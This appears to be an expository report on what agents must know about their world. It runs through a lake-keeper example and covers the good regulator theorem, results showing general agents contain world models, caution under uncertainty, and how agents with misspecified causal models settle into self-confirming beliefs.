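Suppose a float replaces the successor. The lake has four levels and overflows at level 4. Each hour it rises one level if the gate is shut and falls one level if the gate is open. The float rises when the lake reaches level 3, opening the gate, and drops when the lake falls below level 3, shutting it.

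| Float | Level | Gate | Next level | Next float position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | Shut | 2 | Down |
| Down | 2 | Shut | 3 | Up |
| Up | 3 | Open | 2 | Down |

Every row leads to another row of the table, and the lake never reaches level 4, so the float is a good regulator. An observer can read beliefs off the table. When the float is up, it "believes" that the lake is at level 3, and when it is down, that the lake is at level 1 or 2. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the level was 1 or 2, kept the gate shut and saw the float rise would infer that the level was now 3. If the float stayed down, they could infer that the level was exactly 2. The float's belief remains "1 or 2", which is vaguer but true, and the definition allows an agent to forget in this way.

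The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. This holds even if the agent sees only part of its environment. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete time steps, and the beliefs classify states as possible or impossible without assigning them probabilities.

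The beliefs depend on the observer as well as on the float. The last two rows of the table also form a closed loop, and an observer who started from those two alone would say a lowered float is certain that the level is 2. Both descriptions fit the same float, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

The model may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works by staying in place. It has one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the world is in a state from which all goes well. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every witness, and the detective could not solve the case otherwise. Because doorstops are good regulators, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers. Regulation alone sets no minimum on how much an agent must model.

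### Can an agent use the world as its own model?

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can see where it is going has little use for a stored map of the room, which may be out of date. He thought all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of perception and action, without any explicit representation. Richens and colleagues grant that later work has largely supported him, since systems trained without an explicit model have performed a wide range of tasks. But they add that evidence is mounting that such systems form implicit models.

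A suitable body can certainly do part of a brain's work. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, simulated agents that had to move round a racetrack without touching its walls. Each had a round body, two wall sensors, and a controller with two on-off units. Agents with direct access to an accurate model of how the track behaved made almost no use of the controller and mostly reacted. Agents that had to form their own model relied heavily on the controller at first, and the successful ones relied on it less once they had learned. When Langer and Ay cut the connections between the two units, few agents learned the task, and those few combined their information in the predictions instead.

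Langer and Ay compare this to a child learning to ride a bicycle. The child expects going slowly to be easier, as it is with walking and drawing, and has to give up that belief before riding fast enough to stay upright. Afterwards, riding takes little thought. All their agents planned with some model of the track while they learned, so the experiment can't show that learning without one is impossible. But given its results, a skilled agent's simple controller is poor evidence that the agent never needed a model.

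Brooks's case is therefore strongest for an agent that has one fixed task and that someone else, or evolution, has already fitted to its surroundings. The float is such an agent, so it couldn't lower the lake to level 1 for repairs if the town asked.

### What must an agent know if it can pursue many goals?

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues is about agents that can take on such requests. In the theorem, the world is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other.

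A simple goal is to reach one of certain states, or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals completed in order, and its *depth* is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

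They then define a *bounded agent* by two numbers, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

An agent with δ = 0 is optimal for these goals. One with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best policy would, so it may rarely succeed if the goal is hard. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent.

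The theorem is that the agent's policy determines the probability of every transition to within a certain error. The proof is a procedure for extracting these probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know p, the chance that the lake drops below the mark overnight if it starts at the mark with the gate half open. We offer the keeper two projects. In both, he has to bring the lake to the mark on fifty evenings, leave the gate half open overnight, and note each morning whether the lake has dropped below the mark. The first project succeeds if the lake drops on at most k nights, and the second if it drops on more than k. His first action commits him to one of the projects, say opening the gate fully for the first and shutting it for the second.

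Nothing he does later can improve his chances, so he should commit to whichever project is more likely to succeed. We repeat the question for each k, starting from 0. When k is small he chooses "more than k", and when k is large he chooses "at most k". The k at which he switches is close to the number of drops he should expect, so dividing it by 50 gives an estimate of p.

If p is 0.5, "more than 24" and "at most 25" each have a probability of 0.56, so a perfect agent switches at 25 and the estimate is exactly right. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse project only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore switch anywhere from 23 to 27, and the estimate lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

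Each try consists of two simple goals, and the opening commitment adds one more, so fifty tries make a goal of depth 101. The general guarantee is

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.071 if δ is 0, and at most 0.1 if δ is 0.5. These bounds are looser than the example because the proof uses an inequality that holds for distributions of any shape. Greater depth can make up for a lower success rate. An agent that succeeded only a hundredth as often as the best policy would also reveal p to within 0.071 if the goals had depth 10,001.

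Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition table. The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal for this, because the proof uses only about as many either-or goals as there are tries. (Other methods run in a different direction and infer an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world.)

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent. They are right in the sense that such an agent must have the information, but, as they also say, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. A vast list of instructions, one for every goal and history, would satisfy the definition, and the extraction procedure would work on it. Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that the agent needs any part whose function is to represent the world.

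The assumption that every state is reachable from every other matters because the procedure needs fifty tries at the same transition, and the agent must be able to get back to where it started each time. The agent can't do that after the dam collapses, so the theorem doesn't cover the event that the keeper most needs to understand.

### What can the agent leave out?

As p approaches 0, the error bound shrinks more slowly than p itself. If the gate jams once in a thousand uses, then even with δ = 0 and n = 101 the bound is 0.0045, more than four times the true chance. The fifty-try questions couldn't reveal so small a chance anyway, because "no jams in fifty uses" is the likelier outcome whenever the chance of a jam is below about 1.4 per cent. A perfect agent would therefore give the same answers whether the gate jammed once in a hundred uses or never. Richens and colleagues conclude that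 agents with limited depth or some failures can make do with sparse models of the common transitions. But the rare transitions that the theorem lets an agent ignore can matter a great deal to the agent.

Agents that look only one step ahead can leave out far more. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. To choose the gate setting most likely to leave the lake full tomorrow, the keeper needs to know only which setting is best, not how likely it is to work. If every setting had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. An agent needs to know the probabilities only when its goal makes it weigh the chances of one series of events against another.

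Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on trained agents, with a simpler set of questions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, with goals of depth up to 50, the procedure's average error was only 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents planned with an explicit model, which the procedure had no access to. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

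### Does it help to act at random, or not to see?

The original theorem assumes an agent that never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that δ is below one half. This limit comes from the either-or goals. One of the two projects always succeeds, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best policy, yet p cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

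Below that limit, the agent must favour the likelier project when the difference in likelihood is large, and an observer who knows how often it picks each one can still find the switch. The estimate is less accurate than for an agent that never randomises. With fifty tries and p = 0.5, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of 0.11 if δ is 0 and 0.18 if δ is 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 in the original theorem.

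Choosing actions at random is more useful when the agent can't see everything. Cifuentes describes a world with two states that look identical but require different actions. An agent that always responds the same way to what it sees will never get through, but one that acts at random eventually will.

The theorem therefore extends to worlds that the agent sees only partly or not at all. The keeper may be unable to tell where the lake stands or whether it has dropped. If he keeps moving the gate at random, he will eventually have half opened it fifty times with the lake at the mark, and the chance that the lake drops at most k of those times is the same as before. He only has to get his first choice between the projects right, which requires knowing p, though he may never find out that he succeeded.

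The extension holds only because the goals refer to the true states of the world rather than to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, for example, every policy would produce the same observations, so an agent could be perfect at every goal about them while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an agent must know in less extreme cases. He also notes that moving at random is optimal only because the agent has unlimited time, so the result might fail if speed mattered.

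How the keeper states his goal therefore affects what he has to know. If he only has to keep the water at a certain mark on the wall, he can do so perfectly without knowing anything about silt, but to keep a certain amount of water in the lake, he needs to know how fast the silt is building up.

Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original projects combine enormous numbers of sequences, since the lake could drop on exactly 25 nights out of 50 in over 100 trillion orders. His goals have just two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose heavy rain has a probability of 0.3. A perfect agent would rather bet on one heavy night than on four light nights in a row, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. But it would rather bet on three light nights in a row than on one heavy night, because 0.7³ is 0.34. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability is between 0.276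 and 0.318. As the depth n increases, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### What if the world changes?

In all these results the agent faces new goals in a fixed world. An earlier theorem covers changes in the world itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. If the agent performs perfectly, the model is exact.

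Coping with new conditions requires more than a transition table, as Richens and colleagues point out. The agent must also know which way the causal arrows point. Suppose the lake has a gauge whose reading always matches the water level. As with the rain and the forecast, the same table of probabilities fits an arrow in either direction, and a keeper who has the table can take on any new goal as long as the valley stays as it is. But if a boat knocks the gauge out of place, he has to know that the reading depends on the water level, or he will open the gate to correct a flood that hasn't happened.

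### How much can an agent hold?

Suppose the keeper describes the valley with 30 yes-or-no variables. A table with a probability for every combination of their values has 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. If he instead draws a graph in which each variable has arrows from at most three others, called its parents, each variable needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values, and the whole graph needs at most 240. A thirty-first variable would double the table but add at most eight numbers to the graph.

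Whether he can save this much depends on the valley. If the level of the lake depends on ten things, its part of the graph needs 1,024 numbers, and a version with three arrows will be wrong. Even a graph small enough to store may be slow to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities in such graphs is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Even an agent with a good model can control only as much as its responses allow. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, and set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. "Variety" here is the number of different states that something can take. Suppose there are ten kinds of night and the gate has five settings, and that with the gate at any one setting, each kind of night leads to a different morning level. A given setting can then produce a given level on only one kind of night. Five settings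 can produce it on five kinds at most, so the ten kinds of night must lead to at least two different levels, however well the keeper chooses. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Tinbergen's rule is about the number of instruments, while Ashby's law is about the number of settings an instrument can take. The law also limits what an agent can do with a coarse model. The keeper has to tell at least five kinds of night apart to use all five settings well. His successor distinguishes only two conditions, above the mark and below it, so he uses only two settings and has to accept at least five different levels. The law is less restrictive when the environment absorbs disturbances by itself. In a very large lake, a light night and a heavy night may leave the water at the same mark, and then the keeper doesn't have to tell them apart.

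### An agent inside its world

A real agent is part of the world it reasons about and is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a hypothesis detailed enough to be true of everything. Some of what it wants to predict also depends on its own thinking. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that it is wrong to treat the agent and the world as separate things that exchange actions and observations, as this report has done so far. The usual theories do the same, treating an agent like somebody playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can be much more complicated than anything in it.

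Counting states shows part of the problem. If the agent has m possible internal states and the rest of the world has r, the whole world has m × r. The agent has only its m states to record which of these is actual, so unless r is 1, some different states of the world must leave it in the same internal state.

This limits what the agent can know about the present state of the world, but it may still know the laws exactly. The world of Conway's *Game of Life* is a grid of black and white cells, and one short rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent could easily store this rule, but the further ahead it predicts, the more cells it needs to know about. To predict one cell one step ahead, it needs the colours of 9 cells, for two steps 25, and for a hundred steps 40,401.

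In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study worlds such as the *Game of Life*. Such a world is infinite, follows the same local rule everywhere, and can carry out any computation. An agent in it is a finite region that takes in inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. They prove that the rest of the world is, from the agent's perspective, a partially observed Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

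They also prove that the size of any such agent's internal state limits what it can do, so there are always patterns of input and output it can't produce. With unchanging input, for example, an agent with m internal states must return to an earlier state within m steps, so it can't produce a pattern that runs longer than m steps without repeating. A larger agent can produce more patterns, but never all of them. This limit follows from the agent's place in the world, whereas other researchers impose limits on memory or computing time from outside.

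The *big world hypothesis*, which Lewandowski and colleagues take from Javed and Sutton (2024), is that the world is bigger than the agent. If so, the agent may be too small to learn the best fixed policy, and should keep adjusting an approximate one as its circumstances change. To formalise this, Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's *interactivity* as the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from past behaviour. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent which seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

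The second result depends on the chosen goal, interactivity, which measures how much better the agent predicts itself when it keeps learning than when it stops. An agent whose predictions stop changing therefore scores zero by definition. An agent with another goal, such as keeping a lake below a set level, may not have to keep learning. That depends on whether anything relevant to its goal keeps changing.

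### How do the two limits fit together?

The theorems can't contradict each other, because the lower limit applies to a finite world that the agent sees completely and the upper limit to an infinite one that it sees only in part. The two limits are connected through the depth of the agent's goals. The agent in Richens and colleagues chooses each action based on the entire goal and everything that has happened so far, but an agent with limited memory eventually loses its place in a long sequence of tasks. Its capacity therefore limits the depth of the goals it can pursue, and the theorem implies only as much accuracy as goals of that depth require.

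Even in a large world, the theorem requires an agent to know only the probabilities of the events that appear in its goals, at the level of detail in which they appear there. Suppose a night can end in any of a million equally likely states. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the error bound for n = 101 is about 140 times as large, so the agent may know nothing about the individual states. But the extraction procedure works just as well for a set of states as for a single one. If the lake is below the mark in half of those million states, the procedure can recover that probability from the agent's choices to within 0.071. A graph with 240 numbers can therefore be enough in a valley with a billion states, though the agent still has to decide which details are worth keeping.

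Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the limits of general competence. Training an agent to generalise widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it will act in, so an agent can have a guaranteed success rate on long tasks only where such a model can be learned. Elsewhere it has to learn as it goes, only as fast as it can see the results of its actions. The variables that a limited agent leaves out of its model also keep changing. As the silt builds up, the rule for converting a water level into an amount of water seems to the keeper to change.

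## What happens when the agent's rules are uncertain or wrong?

Silt gradually changes the strength of one of the keeper's rules, but the rule keeps the right form, since a higher lake always holds more water. He might also get the form of a rule wrong, for example by mistaking an effect for its cause. An agent that knows it is unsure of a rule's strength can allow for this when it acts, but one that has cause and effect reversed has no such warning, and its own records may seem to support the mistake.

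### How far should the keeper turn the wheel?

Suppose the keeper wants the lake to fall 10 inches by morning, and an inch too much is exactly as bad as an inch too little. Each turn of the wheel lowers the lake by 1 inch on average. The gate draws strongly on some nights and weakly on others, so the effect of a turn has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 0.5 inches. If he makes x turns, the average fall is x and its standard deviation is 0.5x. The expected squared error is therefore

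E[(fall − 10)²] = (x − 10)² + 0.25x²

The first term measures how far off he is on average, and the second how much the result varies. Ten turns are right on average but give 25. Eight turns give 4 + 16 = 20, the lowest possible value. In general,

best setting = target × mean effect ÷ (mean effect² + variance of effect)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The keeper deliberately leaves the lake two inches too high on average, because beyond eight turns the extra variability costs more than the smaller average error saves. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, first drew this conclusion for economic policy.

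If the keeper is instead unsure about the rain, he should make all ten turns. Rain makes the result more variable, but by the same amount however far he turns the wheel. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* credits it to Herbert Simon and to Theil, whose conditions for planning on average rainfall were discussed earlier.

Central bankers took to Brainard's result because they are never sure how much effect a change in interest rates will have. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the central banker Alan Blinder, who advised working out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. Reinhart (2003) likewise reports in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* that many later studies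 had found exceptions.

One exception is when the strength of the instrument varies with whatever else moves the target. Suppose the lake also rises or falls by itself, by an amount that averages zero, and the gate draws best on the nights when the lake is rising. Opening the gate then evens out the result. If the covariance between the gate's strength and the lake's own fall is −3, the best setting is (10 + 3) ÷ 1.25 = 10.4 turns, more than he would make if he were certain. Another exception is when missing the target in one direction does more harm than missing it in the other. If too small a fall might make the dam fail, opening the gate less is not the cautious choice, and he should open it further the less sure he is of its strength.

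Caution can also fail when a problem carries over from one period to the next. A central bank may not know what share of this year's inflation will persist into next year, so the more inflation it tolerates now, the less certain it is about next year's. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) cites a 2002 paper by Ulf Söderström showing that the bank should then respond more aggressively. It also argues that caution can fail because other people have a model of the bank. If they expect it to hold back, they expect higher inflation and set their prices accordingly. The bank ends up doing as much as it would have done without the caution, with inflation further from its target. If people take time to recognise the inflationary shock, the bank can start gently, but it must eventually set the same interest rate as it would have without the caution.

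### What if an arrow points the wrong way?

In all these cases the agent has the right variables and knows which affects which. Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) provides a general way to work out what an agent will believe if its arrows are wrong. The agent has a causal graph R, a subjective diagram of the kind described earlier, and an unlimited record of how often things happen together. It fits the graph to the record by multiplying the probability of each variable given its supposed causes:

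p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | supposed causes of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | supposed causes of xₙ)

Every factor on the right-hand side is a true long-run frequency. If the graph is also correct, their product is the true probability of the whole combination, but an agent with a wrong graph can multiply the wrong factors together even when each one is accurate.

Spiegler's *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017) illustrates this with the "dieter's dilemma", in which a person decides each period whether to take a dietary supplement. The person is healthy half the time, with or without it. A chemical marker in their blood is abnormal only when they are unhealthy and have not taken the supplement. The supplement and the person's health therefore both affect the marker, but the person believes that the supplement affects the marker and the marker affects their health. A healthy period adds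 1 to their payoff and taking the supplement subtracts 0.4, so they would do best never to take it.

Suppose she has taken it on 20 of the last 80 days.

| | Healthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker normal | Unhealthy, marker abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| No supplement | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The marker was normal on all the days with the supplement and on half the days without it. She was healthy on 40 of the 50 days with a normal marker, and on none of the days with an abnormal one. Following her graph, she multiplies these rates and expects to be healthy with probability 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if she takes the supplement and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if she doesn't, an apparent gain of 0.4. But in the same table, she was healthy on 10 of the 20 days with the supplement and 30 of the 60 without it, which is half the days in each case, so the true gain is zero.

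The apparent gain depends on how often she takes it. If she does so on a share q of days,

apparent gain = 0.5 ÷ (1 + q)

When she rarely takes the supplement, a normal marker almost always means that she is healthy. The gain then looks like 0.5, which is more than the cost of 0.4, so she takes it more often. The supplement then produces normal markers on days when she is unhealthy, and the marker becomes a poorer sign of health. If she took it every day, the gain would look like only 0.25, and she would cut down. The apparent gain equals the cost when q is a quarter. Spiegler calls this a *personal equilibrium*: every action the agent takes with positive frequency is the best one according to beliefs fitted to the data that its own behaviour produces. The agent must also try each action occasionally, so that there are data on all of them. In this equilibrium she loses 0.1 a day on average.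 She would always take the supplement if it cost less than 0.25, and never if it cost more than 0.5.

An earlier version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014) describes a government with the same problem. Its debt is high only when it spends freely and growth happens to be low, but the government believes that high debt causes low growth. It therefore credits austerity with growth that would have happened anyway. The more freely it has spent, the stronger the link it sees between debt and growth, and the more attractive austerity looks.

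### Why doesn't she just count?

Unlike the keeper, who overlooked silt, the woman has overlooked no variable, and her table contains everything she needs to find her mistake. Spiegler offers two reasons why she might not make the comparison. Her model leads her to look at only some correlations. Data on the outcome may also be hard to get, so people use a marker instead. For example, a drug trial measures blood pressure because measuring length of life would take decades.

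Her average forecast gives her no reason to reconsider either. She expects a healthy day with probability 0.8 on a quarter of days and 0.4 on the rest, which averages to the true figure of 0.5. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* that an agent's estimates are right on average for every set of true probabilities if and only if its graph directly links every pair of variables that it treats as causes of a third. Her graph meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes. Days with the supplement turn out worse than she expects and days without it turn out better, but she would have to track the two kinds of day separately to notice.

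A wrong graph can be harmless. The woman's would be adequate if she only wanted to predict the marker from the supplement. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives Spiegler's condition for an agent that controls one variable and sees nothing before it acts. Two graphs are *equivalent* if they fit every possible record equally well. The agent judges the effects of its action correctly, whatever the true probabilities, exactly when some graph equivalent to its own has direct links between the action and everything the agent cares about, and treats nothing outside that group as a cause of anything in it.

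The woman could meet this condition by adding an arrow directly from the supplement to her health. When the marker was normal, she was healthy on only 10 of the 20 days with the supplement but on all 30 days without it, so the supplement would look directly harmful. That harm would exactly cancel the apparent gain through the marker, and she would rightly conclude that the supplement made no difference overall. She could also meet the condition by leaving out the marker. With a single arrow from supplement to health, she would simply compare her health on days with and without the supplement. A simpler model can therefore be better than a more detailed one, although a short record might still mislead her by chance.

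The errors can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss about researchers who want to know whether salt shortens life and use blood pressure as the link between the two. Even if salt and length of life are uncorrelated, the chain through blood pressure can imply a correlation of up to 0.5 when all three variables are jointly normal. This limit arises because correlations combine like the cosines of angles. A correlation of zero corresponds to a right angle, which blood pressure can divide into two angles of 45 degrees. Each has a cosine of about 0.71, and multiplying the two gives 0.5. With two variables in between, three angles of 30 degrees give 0.65, and a long enough chain can imply a correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

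### Where does a learner with the wrong model end up?

Spiegler's agents have the wrong arrows, but a model can also be wrong because it allows only certain numbers or a certain shape of curve. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads half the time, and somebody is sure that the probability is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. As she watches more tosses and updates her beliefs by the laws of probability, she will become practically certain that it is 0.6. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that such a learner ends up believing in the parameter values that fit best, where the measure of misfit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

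misfit of θ = Σ q(y) × log[ q(y) ÷ q_θ(y) ]

Here q(y) is the true probability of the outcome y, and q_θ(y) is its probability under the model with parameter θ. If two values of θ tie, beliefs may never settle. For example, someone who allows only 0.25 and 0.75 for the same coin will swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

A person who acts on her beliefs changes what she gets to see, whereas beliefs about the coin don't affect how it falls. Her action and the best-fitting parameter therefore depend on each other. In *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) call a pattern of actions a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if every action in it is optimal under a single belief that gives weight only to the parameters that best fit the data the pattern generates. In a game with several players, this must hold for each of them. Spiegler's personal equilibrium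 is a special case, as *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) points out.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give an example of a worker who overrates her ability. Her average output is her ability plus her effort, multiplied by a rate of return that she has to learn. Suppose that her ability is 1 but she is sure it is 2, that the true return is 1, and that effort costs her half its square. Her best choice, given her beliefs, is to set her effort equal to her estimate of the return. She starts with an effort of 1 and produces 2 on average instead of the 3 she expected. Since she never doubts her ability, she concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts her effort to match. Output falls to 1.67, from which she infers a return of 0.625, so she cuts her effort again. Her effort eventually settles at 0.618. At that level she expects to produce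 (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, which is what she does produce on average, so she has no reason to revise her low estimate of the return. She earns 1.43 after the cost of effort, compared with the 1.5 she would have earned by keeping her effort at 1.

Learning made her worse off, because each correction produced results that made another correction in the same direction seem necessary. The woman with the supplement had the opposite experience, since the more she took it, the less it seemed to do. If acting on a wrong belief weakens it, the agent may not settle on any one action.

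A monopolist in another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is in this position. He can charge 2, at which he sells 34 units on average, or 10, at which he sells 2, so the low price brings in 68 and the high one 20. He is sure that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines he considers possible don't include the true one. While he charges 2, the best-fitting of them predicts that he would sell 10 units at the high price and take in 100, so he raises the price, and sells 2. After enough sales at the high price, every line that fits predicts that the low price would bring in more than 50, so he returns to it. In the only equilibrium, he charges the high price one time in 36. His best-fitting line then predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, so he is wrong about both even though he has tried each many times.

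### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Suppose the keeper believes that opening the canal outlet would burst its pipe. He never opens it, so nothing he sees can prove him wrong. In a *self-confirming equilibrium* like this one, each agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes as a result of its actions, though they may be false about actions it never takes. The idea dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s and doesn't require a misspecified model. The keeper may accept that the pipe could be sound but lack evidence that it is. The monopolist's equilibrium is not self-confirming, because his belief conflicts with his sales figures. He keeps it only because every other line he is willing to consider fits them worse.

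In 1999 the economist Thomas Sargent used self-confirming beliefs to explain why a government might keep inflation too high. Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* translates his argument into causal graphs. The government relies on the *Phillips curve*, a relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. An example with invented numbers shows how the mistake sustains itself. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent whenever people correctly foresee inflation, whatever its level, and each point of inflation they don't foresee lowers unemployment by one point. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment, so it should aim for zero inflation, which would give a sum of 25.

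The government's rule leaves out what people expect. It aims for 5 per cent inflation, people expect 5 per cent, and the actual figure comes out a little above or below by accident. In years when inflation is a point too high, unemployment is a point lower. The government fits a line to these years and gets

unemployment = 10 − inflation

According to this line, cutting inflation to zero would raise unemployment to 10 per cent, for a total of 100. Keeping inflation at 5 per cent gives 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest total on the line. So the agent keeps inflation there, and the next year's figures fall on the same line.

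The government is right about everything in its records. But it is wrong about what would happen if it lowered inflation and people came to expect the lower rate, and it never produces data on that. Frisch distrusted this kind of relation, which holds only as long as the policy behind it does. Even a government that had heard of a theory that includes expectations could be unable to tell whether that theory or its own was right, because both predict the same figures when the target is constant.

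The government could find out by varying its inflation target openly. If the announced changes in inflation were as variable as the accidental ones, the fitted line would show unemployment falling by only half a point for each point of inflation, and the case for inflation would look weaker. But a government that believes the original line expects the experiment to raise unemployment considerably.

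### When does learning correct the error?

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent settles on a single action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The converse fails, because learning may lead away from some equilibria. They also report a result for agents with a finite list of actions and outcomes. If such an agent starts with beliefs close enough to those that best fit an action's results, it will very probably settle on that action permanently if and only if the action is the only optimal one under every best-fitting belief. When this condition holds, taking the action produces data that keep the agent's beliefs near where they started, and an unlucky run of results is unlikely to shift them enough to change its choice.

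Patience doesn't reliably help. A patient agent would give up some immediate reward to experiment if it expected to learn something. But at a steady state where all its best-fitting beliefs make the same predictions about the results of the actions it takes, it expects to learn nothing, so it behaves like an impatient agent. Patience can also do harm. Esponda and Pouzo cite work by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which patient agents always see a benefit in experimenting further and never settle, where impatient agents would.

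Other people's actions can also change the effect. In a version with two overconfident workers, each worker's effort raises the return on the other's, and a little overconfidence can leave both better off by making them work harder.

An agent's own actions sometimes remove the error instead of adding to it. The newcomer at the dam misread his predecessor's logbook because the predecessor had opened the gate only on rainy nights. Suppose the newcomer, who can't see the rain, keeps his own logbook and opens the gate on some nights and not on others. Because his choices are unrelated to the rain, his averages will come out at the true values, 4.6 for open and 1 for shut. Ambuehl and colleagues report a similar finding by Spiegler, that the harm from controlling for the wrong variables depends greatly on whether the agent's own actions generate the data. The woman with the supplement also makes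 choices unrelated to her health, but this doesn't help her because she never makes the comparison it would correct.

### What do people do in the laboratory?

All these agents keep their models whatever happens. Real people can drop a model that doesn't fit the data, and *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) tests how well they do so. Subjects chose between two levels of investment without knowing how investment affected the payoff. For each level, an adviser explained a causal model in ordinary words and said what it predicted. One or both models could be wrong. Before choosing, subjects could look at any of 18 charts showing the actual correlations among the four variables.

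About three fifths of the subjects consistently worked out which correlations the models implied, looked up the ones on which the models differed, and rejected the model that didn't fit. Another fifth caught an error only if it showed up in a simple correlation between two variables, and missed it if they had to hold a third variable fixed. The last fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes did not change these results. In this experiment, a single chart of supplement use against health would have shown the woman with the supplement that her model was wrong. But unlike the subjects, she has no rival model to compare with hers and no such charts to consult.

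People who could not or did not rule out a model mostly chose the option with the better worst case. This caution differs from that of the keeper's eight turns because it doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is. The result is also evidence against a theory of political persuasion in which people adopt whichever story promises them most.

Ambuehl and Jindi Huang tested the supplement problem itself in a 2025 experiment, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise. The only graph that makes the useless action look effective is the chain through the marker. Anyone who reasons with that chain must also believe that the action would make no difference if the marker were held fixed. Many subjects thought that the action worked and would still work with the marker fixed, so they can't have been fitting the chain. Their beliefs didn't match a weighted mixture of graphs either. But when the experimenters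 changed the conditions, subjects' choices moved in the direction that Spiegler's theory predicts. They moved much less than predicted, possibly because people choose somewhat at random. The theory seems to capture the direction of the feedback better than it captures people's beliefs.

Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, propose a sharper test of whether people act on a fitted causal chain. Under their analysis plan, subjects play 80 rounds in each condition. In some conditions the chain is false. In others it is true, and the probabilities match those that a believer in the chain would infer from the false case. If people act on a fitted chain, they should behave the same way in both cases.

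Even a direct count doesn't always persuade people. In a typical experiment, subjects see that 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, and so did 16 of 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80 per cent in both groups, yet the average subject concludes that the medicine works. People may reasonably reach this conclusion if they start out pessimistic about recovery, because 100 patients give them more evidence against that pessimism than 20 do, so they remain more pessimistic about the untreated group.

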